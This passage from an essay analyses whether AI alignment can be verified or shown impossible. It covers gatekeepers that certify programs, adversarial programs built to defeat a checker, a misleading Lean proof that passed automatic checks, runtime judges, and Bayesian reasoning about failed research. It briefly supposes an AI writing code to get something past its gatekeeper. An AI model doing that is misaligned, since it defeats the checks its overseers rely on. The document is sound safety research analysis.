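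Some rules are harder to check than this one because even a violation can be impossible to confirm. A confidentiality rule might require a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one version of the report is shorter so far, the program may have stopped writing it or may only be slow, so a leak can be impossible to confirm. If a rule says a program must eventually answer every request, observing the program can confirm neither a violation nor compliance. An unanswered request might be answered at the next step, and an answer to one request is no evidence that the next will be answered.

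He advises people who write rules to require visible behavior that a finite record can confirm, such as the program publishing a signed statement before it acts. But someone still has to show that programs that obey the rule are safe, which may be as hard as the original question.

### A program whose safety nobody knows

The previous section described a program that goes through the even numbers and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle changes the ending so that the program opens the safe when it finds such a number. This version is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18. He ran the program for up to a million steps, and it did not open the safe. For comparison, he ran a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and it opened the safe at step 1,001.

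No gatekeeper can certify the Goldbach program today because mathematicians don't have a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. With a proof, a gatekeeper could certify it. Undecidability doesn't explain the failure because, as with halting, it applies to the whole collection of programs rather than to any one of them.

A proof can end this kind of ignorance. A weaker version of the conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (A prime has one, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved it for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved it for every even number above 2 without that assumption, and that the proof passed a check in the formal language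 Lean. Consider a program that looks for a counterexample to this weaker version and opens the safe if it finds one. No gatekeeper could have certified the program in August, but one could by the end of September, even though Rice's theorem was true the whole time.

In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues used a similar example to illustrate the difficulty of containment: "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. At the time, about 40 of the candidates with five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024, although the general busy beaver problem is still undecidable.

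A single program's behavior might still be both unknown and undecidable. Goldbach's conjecture could be true but unprovable from the usual axioms, and then no certificate based on those axioms would exist. Nobody knows whether this is the case, and the theorems about checkers give no reason to think it is.

A certificate also has to be about the right statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, written in Lean. It replaced an exact equation with a subtraction that can't go below zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six automatic checks Karazoupis ran. A gatekeeper that accepted it as a certificate for the Goldbach program would admit the program without any evidence.

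### What a time limit changes

Real systems usually have time limits. If a program may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper only has to determine whether it opens the safe within T steps. This is decidable because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox (an isolated environment where opening the safe has no effect) and see whether it opens the safe.

A cleverer gatekeeper might hope to read the code and answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can do this reliably for every program:

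1. Suppose that a checker D always correctly determines whether a program opens the safe within T steps.
2. A programmer can write a program that runs D on the program's own text and waits for the verdict.
3. If the verdict is "permitted", the program opens the safe. If it is "forbidden", the program does nothing.
4. If D finishes with enough steps to spare, the program acts within the limit and the verdict is wrong.
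5. Since D is always right, it must take so long on this program that the limit runs out first.

D therefore needs about T steps, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. In the worst case, a check that is always right can't be much faster than the sandbox. The program that produces this worst case is also short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of T.

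Pérez-Acle tested this on eight gatekeepers, writing a program against each one at each of eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. Every gatekeeper was wrong every time except the one that ran the program for the whole limit, which was always right. The seven that failed included one that ran programs for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, and one that flipped a coin.

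Real computers have finite memory, so the halting theorem does not apply to them, but the same result does. A program with m bits of memory must stop or start repeating itself within 2^m steps, so 2^m can serve as the time limit. A checker that is always right may then need on the order of 2^m steps. It also needs more memory than the programs it checks, give or take a small amount. Melo and colleagues point out that checking the checker would take an even larger computer, and so on without end.

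### What a gatekeeper can still admit

Most gatekeepers don't need to classify every program correctly. They must admit the programs that people have to run and keep out the unsafe ones, but they may refuse some harmless programs that nobody needs. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the set the gatekeeper must admit, and A the set it does admit. The requirement is then O ⊆ A ⊆ P. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement if and only if some decidable set A lies between O and P.

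Such sets can be infinite and still easy to recognize. His smallest example is the set of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. Linux uses a more practical set. Before Linux loads an extension called an eBPF program, a verifier tries to prove that the program is safe. It rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some that are safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof of safety. Finding the proof is hard, but that falls to the program's author, and the system receiving the program only has to check it.

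For any certifier that never makes a false certification, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the certifier fails to certify. The program searches for proof that the certifier has approved it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approving the program would therefore be a mistake, so the certifier never does, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

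The gatekeeper has refused a harmless and useless program, and the safe is still shut. A gatekeeper that refuses every program it can't certify never admits a violation, however cunning the programmer. It may also refuse useful programs that are safe, and the theorem doesn't determine how much usefulness is lost. That depends on how often somebody can prove that a program people want is safe.

Pérez-Acle measured how many safe machines a crude rule would admit, using machines with three to five states, small enough for a computer to classify them all exactly. The rule, "admit only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere", admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. Undecidability did not cause it to reject the rest, since a better rule could have admitted every safe machine.

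### How often random programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle also measured how well simple tests work on programs that nobody designed to beat them. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and counted the unsafe ones that hadn't yet opened the safe.

An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. Of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, the typical unsafe program first opened the safe between its second and sixth step.

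He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical." Short tests catch nearly all random offending programs, although any fixed test gets worse as programs get longer. But a program written to defeat a particular gatekeeper always makes it err, abstain or run out of time.

The evidence for the reassuring half of this is limited. Pérez-Acle left out programs whose status his methods couldn't establish, and a program that misbehaves very late is more likely to be among them. Random strings of instructions also rarely do anything deliberate, whereas a programmer with bad intentions could easily make a useful program act only on a certain date or after a certain message. He says himself that the figures don't estimate how deployed AI systems behave. They suggest that the theorem is a minor problem for a gatekeeper checking code from a careless author. If the AI writing the code may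 want to get something past the gatekeeper, the adversarial case applies, and short tests are poor protection, but refusing any program that lacks a proof still works.

### Building only what can be checked

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but Melo and colleagues point out that developers don't have to build arbitrary programs. Developers can start with a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system they build this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

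They care most about whether the AI halts. An ordinary neural network applies simple operations in a fixed number of layers, so each run takes a fixed amount of computation and always ends. Suppose its input has L bits and a "judge" program decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. Someone could run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each output, so alignment, in the sense of satisfying the judge every time, is decidable.

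Trying every input is also far too slow. A page of text is about 24,000 bits, so there would be more than 10^7,000 inputs to try. Melo and colleagues mention a better method, which uses the fact that many common networks divide their inputs into regions and behave linearly within each. But the number of regions can also grow exponentially.

Guaranteed halting isn't enough by itself to make a rule checkable, despite the title of Melo and colleagues' paper. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample. For any machine M, there is a program that on input n outputs 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but it obeys the rule "always output 0" exactly when M never halts, so no checker can decide the rule for all programs of this kind. The example works because n can be any whole number. Melo and colleagues avoid it by also fixing the size of the input.

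*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that verification is intractable even for finite systems that always halt, because it is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. The paper notes that its result makes only some safety properties intractable to verify.

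Melo and colleagues propose an easier method that needs no advance verification. The system runs the judge on each output the network produces. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a fallback that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network outputs. For example, suppose a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If it outputs 1.3, a final step can reduce that to 1. This guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but the system may still be wrong about whether the picture shows a cat.

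They acknowledge that the filter takes extra computing time and that fallback outputs can make the system less accurate. They also assume that someone has already written the judge, a program that expresses what people want and always halts, and they call this the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks a probability is one line of code, but one that checks a plan of action has to predict what the plan would do. If the output is another program that someone intends to run, the judge, like the gatekeeper in the sections above, will need a time limit or a policy of refusing what it can't prove safe. A judge that sees one output at a time might also miss harm that builds up over many short runs, each of which halts as required.

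The restriction therefore removes the undecidability, but it moves much of the remaining difficulty into writing the judge. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether people can write a good enough one.

### Which guarantees can go together

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that an alignment checker can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three, when alignment means acceptable behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete checker never rejects an aligned one. A checker is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system.

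| What the checker keeps | Example | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Exact solvers such as Reluplex, on bounded networks | Speed: running time can grow exponentially |
| Soundness and tractability | Methods that calculate limits on a network's output over a region | Completeness: some safe systems get no certificate |
| Completeness and tractability | Scoring systems on a test or a stand-in for the real goal | Soundness: some unsafe systems pass |

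Having two of the properties doesn't by itself make a checker useful. A checker that always outputs "aligned" is complete and fast, and one that always outputs "misaligned" is sound and fast. The usefulness of a sound checker depends on how many aligned systems it certifies, and that of a complete checker on how many misaligned systems it wrongly certifies.

The first of Agarwal's two reasons why a checker can't have all three is computational. Rice's theorem applies to programs that can carry out any computation. Deployed language models have limited input length and numerical precision, so, as Agarwal notes, the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. For them, the argument relies on a weaker fact, that verifying properties of common neural networks is NP-hard. This rules out a fast, exact checker for all such networks only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. It also concerns the networks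 that are hardest to verify, and developers might build easier ones.

The other reason is supposed to hold even if P = NP. Agarwal illustrates it with systems that consist of a single number θ between 0 and 1. Each system takes an input x, also between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output for every input outside the gap between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries finitely many inputs, none of them in that gap, can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

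That is right only if the checker is limited to trying inputs, and Agarwal's definition of a checker doesn't include that limit. A checker that can read the code will find θ there and can compare it with 0.05 in one step, so it is sound, complete and fast. For anyone who has the system's code and parameters, such as its developer, only the computational barrier remains.

Agarwal's own experiment shows that reading a network's parameters can establish a guarantee for infinitely many inputs. The network had two inputs and 32 internal units, and was trained to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A method called interval bound propagation uses the network's parameters to calculate a guaranteed minimum output over a whole region. It certified that the output was at least 0.5 throughout a region covering 49% of the square. For regions covering 64% or more, the method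 was inconclusive.

The failure on the full square is better evidence about this one method than about the three-way limit, which Agarwal takes it to confirm. Each of the network's 32 units switches on along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so an exact method could settle the question for this network almost immediately. A network with billions of parameters can have an astronomically large number of pieces, and neither Agarwal's method nor an exact one is known to work at that scale.

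### Two stronger claims

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that aligning AI by machine learning is a "fundamental logical contradiction" and offers five mathematical arguments for this. The supposed contradiction is that people use machine learning because they can't list every rule for acting in the world, yet could teach a system to be safe only with examples that cover every rule in every context. But a system that generalizes can be right about cases that no example covered, which is why people use machine learning at all. Perhaps no system generalizes perfectly where safety is concerned, but that would need a separate argument.

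One of the five is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, and so probably intractable, even if some errors are acceptable. The proof converts a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system that is unsafe on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. There are 2^m inputs, and in the hardest case only one is unsafe, so the proof covers only tolerated error rates below 1 in 2^m.

Yao says that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, but the intractability proof covers that rate only for systems small enough to test exhaustively. The proof applies to error rates below 1 in 2^m, and one in a billion is below that only if m is 29 or less. Such a system has at most about 540 million inputs, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Yao also says that one in a billion falls in the intractable range for complex systems. Checking a large system to that standard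 may well be very hard, but this proof doesn't show it.

Another argument is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a network's parameters, as a line has no area on a page, so a random choice would almost certainly never hit one. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters, and counts a network as safe if its margin is at least some number ε. But if a network's margin is greater than ε, all networks with close enough parameters are safe too, and together they have a positive volume. According to the proof, one can always find a change that pushes the margin below ε, but that change may have to be large. In Yao's own simulation of 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas the expected number would be zero if safe policies had measure zero.

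A related argument counts possible behaviours. Four input bits can take 16 values, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign a yes or no to each value. If exactly one of these assignments is safe, safe behaviour is rare, and it quickly becomes rarer with more bits. But the share of assignments that are safe depends on what safety requires. If it requires a particular answer on only one of the 16 inputs, half of the assignments are safe. Rarity also doesn't make a behaviour impossible to build. Exactly one of the 65,536 assignments correctly determines whether two two-bit numbers are equal, and engineers routinely build that circuit because they don't choose circuits at random.

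Yao also states that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a system that none of them can align. One counterexample is a technique that replaces the system with one that always gives a safe default answer. This is useless in practice, but the theorem as stated doesn't require the resulting system to be useful. A version that did would have to specify how useful the system must be, and would need a new proof.

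The other strong claim starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues give the mathematical basis for a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* paper. They argue that any AI able to carry out every computation, and working within some formal framework, will meet true statements that the framework can't prove. It must then rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which they say makes its behaviour unpredictable and impossible to control fully. They contrast such systems with ones limited to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication. An algorithm can decide every statement in Presburger arithmetic, so they call those systems predictable, but too limited for general intelligence.

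The contrast holds for statements, but it extends to behaviour only if we also assume that a system that reasons about an incomplete subject must itself act in ways nobody can foresee. A counterexample is a program that searches for a proof of any arithmetical statement a user types in, and prints the proof if it finds one. A user can give it any halting question, and Turing's theorem means that no algorithm can always predict whether the search will end. Yet the program only searches and prints, and anyone who reads its code can prove that it will never open a safe. This remains true if someone adds rules of thumb for choosing which proofs to try first.

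King's College London's article about the paper, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, says the result makes "perfect guaranteed alignment impossible". In it, Hector Zenil, the paper's senior author, says they have shown that sufficiently strong AI "cannot be fully controlled or predicted". If "fully" means that no method can predict everything about every sufficiently general program, Turing had already proved this by 1936. If it means that nobody can guarantee any particular safety property of any such program, the proof-searching program is a counterexample. Whether people could give a similar guarantee for an AI that acts in the world depends on how they build it and what they want to guarantee. Gödel's theorem applies equally whether or not a design would allow such a guarantee.

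## What failed attempts show

Nobody has proved that aligning a superintelligence is impossible, and nobody knows how to do it. Some people infer from the long, unsuccessful search for a method that it probably can't be done. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance, because its premise is that people don't know something. Optimists make the same kind of argument when they conclude that alignment must be possible because nobody has proved it impossible.

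The textbook example of an argument from ignorance is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", and logic books have listed such arguments as fallacies since John Locke. Scholars have become more lenient. According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002), most agree that such arguments are logically invalid, but not all of them think they are fallacious. Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) discusses everyday conversations in which they are reasonable, as well as notorious misuses such as the Salem witch trials.

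Douglas Walton judges missing evidence by asking whether you would have it if the claim were true. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) repeats his example of a railway timetable. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, you can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop.

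They add an example that fits the optimists' version. You ask the organizer of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she replies that he hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, her reply is no evidence that he is coming. But if Smith has answered, he is coming. Similarly, the lack of an impossibility proof is a reason for optimism only to the extent that somebody would have found one by now if alignment were impossible.

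### Evidence that comes in degrees

Usually nobody can be sure that a search would have succeeded. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, therefore replaces Walton's condition with a weaker one about probabilities. Suppose you look for bear tracks in the snow around your cabin and find none. This is evidence that no bear has visited, as long as tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. It is not evidence if you never looked, or if you are staying with a friend who covers up bear tracks. Stephens points out that this condition settles only which way you should change your mind, not how far.

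How much a failure to find something shows depends largely on how good the test is at detecting it, which statisticians call the test's sensitivity. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) compares drug trials with ghosts. A good trial would probably reveal a toxic effect if there were one, so a clean result is a good reason to think the drug is safe. We have no comparable way to detect ghosts, so the lack of a disproof is hardly a reason to think they exist. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) concluded that the textbook fallacies are "not unsound but simply weak".

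Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that geologists who study the distant past treat missing evidence as significant even when they did not much expect to find any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The objection succeeds against the view that missing evidence counts only when finding it was highly likely, but not against Stephens, who would say that the evidence in such cases is weak. Brewer's suggestion is still useful for alignment, where the related hypothesis to investigate is that the search so far could have found a solution.

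### The size of the update

Let p be the probability, before anyone starts looking, that a solution exists. Let q be the probability that the effort so far would have found a solution if there is one. Assume also that nobody will mistakenly announce a solution when none exists. Before the search, there are three possibilities:

- A solution exists and people find it, with probability pq.
- A solution exists and people miss it, with probability p(1 − q).
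- No solution exists, with probability 1 − p.

If people fail, they have not found a solution, which leaves the other two cases. Their total probability is p(1 − q) + (1 − p) = 1 − pq. The probability that a solution exists is now the share of this total in which people missed it:

P(solution exists | failure) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The general equation in Hahn and colleagues reduces to this one when a test never gives a false alarm.

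Suppose p = 0.8, so that 80 of 100 problems have solutions. If q = 0.3, people solve 24 of those 80 and miss 56. The unsolved problems are these 56 and the 20 that have no solution, so the chance that an unsolved problem has a solution is 56/76, or about 0.74. If q = 0.95, people solve 76 and miss 4, so the chance is 4/24, or about 0.17. Two people who started with the same opinion and observed the same failure can therefore reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how good the search was.

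| Probability before the search (p) | q = 0.05 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The starting probability also matters, but failed attempts change the odds that a solution exists only by multiplying them by 1 − q, where q is the probability that the attempts would have succeeded if a solution existed. Someone who starts at a probability of 0.8, or odds of four to one, should come to think a solution less likely than not only if q is above 0.75. The argument that "we tried and failed" is therefore mostly about q, and anyone who makes it should explain why q is high.

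A single figure for q doesn't reflect that easy solutions are more likely to be found than hard ones. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that a problem has an easy solution, a 40% chance that it has only a hard one, and a 20% chance that it has none. Suppose also that people would have found an easy solution by now with probability 0.9, and a hard one with probability 0.02. If nobody has found a solution, the probability of an easy one falls to about 6%, while that of a hard one rises to 62% and that of no solution to 32%. The total probability of a solution has only fallen from 80% to 68%, but nearly all of that 68% is for a hard one. Failed attempts can thus be strong evidence that a problem won't be solved soon but weak evidence that it can't be solved at all.

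### How good has the search been?

Nobody has measured q for alignment, but we can look at what it depends on, starting with the number of people who have tried.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one.) The technical figure has grown by about 21% a year and would reach roughly 730 in 2026 at that rate. If it had always grown at that rate, the total technical effort through 2025 would be about 3,500 years of full-time work, over 40% of it from 2023 to 2025.

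These numbers are rough. The author looked at organizations' team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made a self-described intuitive guess for each. A commenter noticed that every revision to the historical figures had raised them, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Another thought the 2015 figure was too high. The count also includes many people who aren't looking for a way to align superintelligence. For example, about 100 of the 600 work at three organizations that mainly test existing models.

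Even an exact headcount would not determine q. In the same discussion, someone listed the Apollo program as needing about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation as needing one, Newton. We don't know which of these alignment resembles, if either. The figures do show that the effort is small and recent for a problem of this importance, so it is hard to argue for a q anywhere near 0.95.

Ten failed attempts are stronger evidence that a problem is impossible if the attempts differed. Suppose the probability that a solution exists is initially 0.8, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a solution if there is one. Let q be the chance that at least one attempt succeeds if a solution exists. If the attempts are independent, q is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and ten failures lower the probability that a solution exists to about 0.58. If all ten depend on the same idea and so succeed or fail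 together, q is only 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.78.

Copies of an AI model doing research are a clear example of attempts that aren't independent. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude worked in parallel on a training problem. Without different starting points, they all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. In a later experiment on ten kinds of misbehavior, Anthropic found that 98% of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used the same published technique. A thousand failures from such a group might be only slightly better evidence that a problem is impossible than one failure. Human researchers who read the same papers and work for the same few companies probably have a milder form of this problem.

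**Recognizing a solution.** The officer filling the dormitory can check a selection in an afternoon. Alignment researchers can't check a method for superintelligence in the same way, because there is no superintelligence to try it on. Someone may already have published a method that would work, without anyone knowing it. So q is the chance of devising a solution multiplied by the chance of recognizing it. Even if researchers were 95% likely to have devised one, a 30% chance of recognizing it would make q about 0.29, and their failure would lower the probability that the problem is solvable only from 0.8 to about 0.74.

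Anyone who tolerates no failures at all, as Yampolskiy does, needs a proof, because no finite number of tests could confirm that a method never fails. If researchers are unlikely to have found such a proof even for a method that works, we should expect to see no recognized solution whether or not one exists, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the problem is impossible.

Researchers can experiment with substitutes for the real case. In the first Anthropic experiment, a weak model trained a stronger one, as a stand-in for people overseeing an AI smarter than they are. Such experiments make researchers more likely to recognize a good idea, but how much more likely depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real case. The best method from the first experiment made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training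 system. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial was early and tested only one idea.

The same experiment suggests AI could increase the amount of research very quickly. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The nine Claudes then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and closed 97% of the gap at a cost of about $18,000.

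*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the experiment on ten kinds of misbehavior. On deception, Claude's methods closed on average 85% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, while those of six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't reliably judge.

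AI is therefore likely to raise q more for some problems than for others. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates running experiments from conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He thinks current AI is best suited to running experiments, and that designing the measurements is often the hardest part. For example, frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, says it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. If a solution requires both kinds of work, more experiments can't raise q above the chance of getting the conceptual part right.

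In mathematics, where answers are easier to check, AI has already shown that some failed attempts meant little. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt. Because Gowers is an outstanding mathematician, his failures would have seemed like good evidence that the problems were very hard. If AI becomes as good at alignment research as it is at mathematics, the failures of the past twenty years will be weak evidence about what it can find. But if it then fails as well, after a large and varied effort, that will be much better evidence of impossibility than anything we have now.

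### Breaking a cipher and designing one

Cryptographers usually can't prove that a cipher (a method of encoding messages) is secure, so they trust ciphers that many clever people have tried and failed to break. The same reasoning can seem to show that alignment is impossible, because many clever people have tried to solve it and nobody has succeeded.

Wei Dai explained why this doesn't carry over in a comment on *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, a 2019 post by paulfchristiano, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post imagines a box that quickly finds the best input for any function, and asks whether someone could use it to build an aligned AI nearly as efficient as an unaligned one. Christiano hoped for either a design or an argument that none is possible, and thought that "when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument for why". Dai replied that cryptography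 offers little support for this, and distinguished four tasks:

| Task | What has to be true | What cryptographers do |
|---|---|---|
| Break a given cipher | Some attack works | Individual researchers find the attack |
| Show that a given cipher is secure | Every attack fails | Many people try to break it and fail |
| Design a fast, secure cipher | For some fast cipher, every attack fails | The whole field takes part in government-sponsored contests |
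| Show that no cipher above a certain speed is secure | For every such cipher, some attack works | They leave the question unsolved |

Dai thinks showing that aligned AI is impossible is like the task in the last row. The claim to be shown has the form ∀x ∃s ¬B(x, s), meaning that every design x fails in some situation s. Dai calls failure to design a secure cipher above a certain speed "really weak evidence that it's impossible".

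The difference is again in q, which will usually be lower for designing a cipher than for attacking one, given the same number of people and years. Attackers have a single fixed target, and they know they have succeeded when they can read the messages. Designers have to search through all possible ciphers, and each promising candidate needs its own long period of attacks before anyone should trust it. They may give up on a good design or never think of it.

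In the comment that Dai was answering, Christiano had conceded that an impossible problem might have no clear argument for its impossibility. He had also said that designing something isn't obviously harder than finding a flaw in it, since both kinds of task include problems that nobody can solve. Dai granted that this might be true of the raw computation, but replied that people also have to be convinced that a problem has been solved. Christiano is right that a problem's logical form alone doesn't determine how hard it is. Failed attempts could be strong evidence of impossibility if a design problem had few candidate solutions and a quick test for each, but alignment has many candidates and no quick test.

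Dai's analysis doesn't support optimists who cite the lack of an impossibility proof. Aligned AI could be impossible even if there is no short argument for this that a person could follow, and in that case we should expect not to have a proof.

Dai also suggested that attempting an easier problem first would be more informative. If researchers couldn't design an aligned AI even when it was allowed far more data or computing power than an unaligned one, this would be "fairly strong evidence" that an efficient aligned AI is impossible or beyond our abilities. Failing at an easier problem is stronger evidence because q should be higher for it. Christiano asked what would count as a solution to the easier problem, and whether a very fast imitation of a human would qualify. Dai thought it probably wouldn't, because the imitation might have selfish goals. Until they settled what counted as a solution,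 they could not have judged whether an attempt had failed.

### How long problems stay open

The age of a problem may be a warning sign. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, provides data from mathematics. The group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated the fraction still open after a given number of years, using a standard method that accounts for conjectures nobody has resolved yet.

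An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. On this curve, half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. A conjecture that has been open for a century has the same chance of being resolved in the next year as a new one, about 0.6%. If the curve is right, a conjecture's age alone does not suggest that it will stay open longer than others.

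The oldest organization in the list of technical AI safety groups dates from 2000. On this curve, mathematicians would resolve about 14% of conjectures in 25 years. If q for alignment were the same, 25 years without a solution would lower the probability that alignment is solvable from 0.8 to about 0.78, which is almost no evidence of impossibility.

That calculation is only an illustration, because the data are a poor match for alignment. Mathematicians resolve a conjecture by proving or refuting it, so the half-life measures the time needed to get an answer, not the time needed to find something that exists. A conjecture is also a precise statement, unlike most versions of the alignment problem. Bergal warns that the sample is biased, since people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved or especially hard. She also warns that few data points cover the longest times.

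The data also predate AI that can do research mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved over half of the problems in First Proof, a test of their mathematical ability. A half-life based on centuries of human work is unlikely to hold now that AI can attempt hundreds of conjectures.

### Partial progress and new sub-problems

Researchers who fail to solve a problem usually still solve part of it or find that it contains several others. People who think the problem is solvable and people who think it is impossible then both cite the result as evidence. According to Stephens, an observation favors the existence of a solution only when that observation is more likely if a solution exists than if none does.

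Suppose the housing officer has placed 99 of the 100 students she needs. Her progress is no evidence of whether the task is possible, because she could expect to get this far either way. If the students belong to 99 clubs, as in the impossible version of her task, she can place one from each club but can't place another. If they belong to 100 clubs, she can place 99 students in the same way and then choose the last from the remaining club.

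Rising scores on alignment benchmarks are also somewhat ambiguous evidence about whether alignment is possible. They are good evidence that people can reduce the failures the benchmarks measure, which matters to anyone who would accept a low failure rate. But we should expect scores to rise whether or not anyone can align a superintelligence. A method that kept working on much more capable models without adjustment, for example, would be stronger evidence that alignment is possible, because we wouldn't expect one if alignment were impossible.

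Newly found sub-problems can also be taken as evidence that a problem is solvable or that it isn't. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that a recent idea has led to a "host of concrete technical problems", and that progress on them has clarified the overall picture. He reasonably counts this as a success, because definite questions are easier to work on than vague worries. A pessimist could reply that the list of unsolved problems has grown.

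The chance of success depends on how the sub-problems fit together. If a plan needs solutions to all five, and each has an independent 90% chance of being solvable, the plan has only a 59% chance of working. If they are five separate routes to the same goal, each with an independent 30% chance of working, there is an 83% chance that at least one works. Discovering a sixth would lower the chance of success in the first case and raise it in the second.

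It also matters whether failed attempts meet new obstacles or the same one. If the officer tries to add a hundredth student and finds each time that the newcomer shares a club with someone already on the list, she may notice the pattern, count the clubs and prove that her task is impossible. Alignment researchers who keep meeting the same obstacle in very different designs should also look for a proof. If they can state what causes the obstacle and show that every design must have that cause, they will no longer need to rely on their failures as evidence of impossibility.

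## Past claims of impossibility and possibility

Mathematicians failed to square the circle for more than two thousand years before one of them proved that it can't be done. Inventors also failed for centuries to build a flying machine, and eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, a leading astronomer argued that they would probably keep failing. The two records of failure looked similar, but only the mathematician had a proof that success was impossible.

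### Squaring the circle

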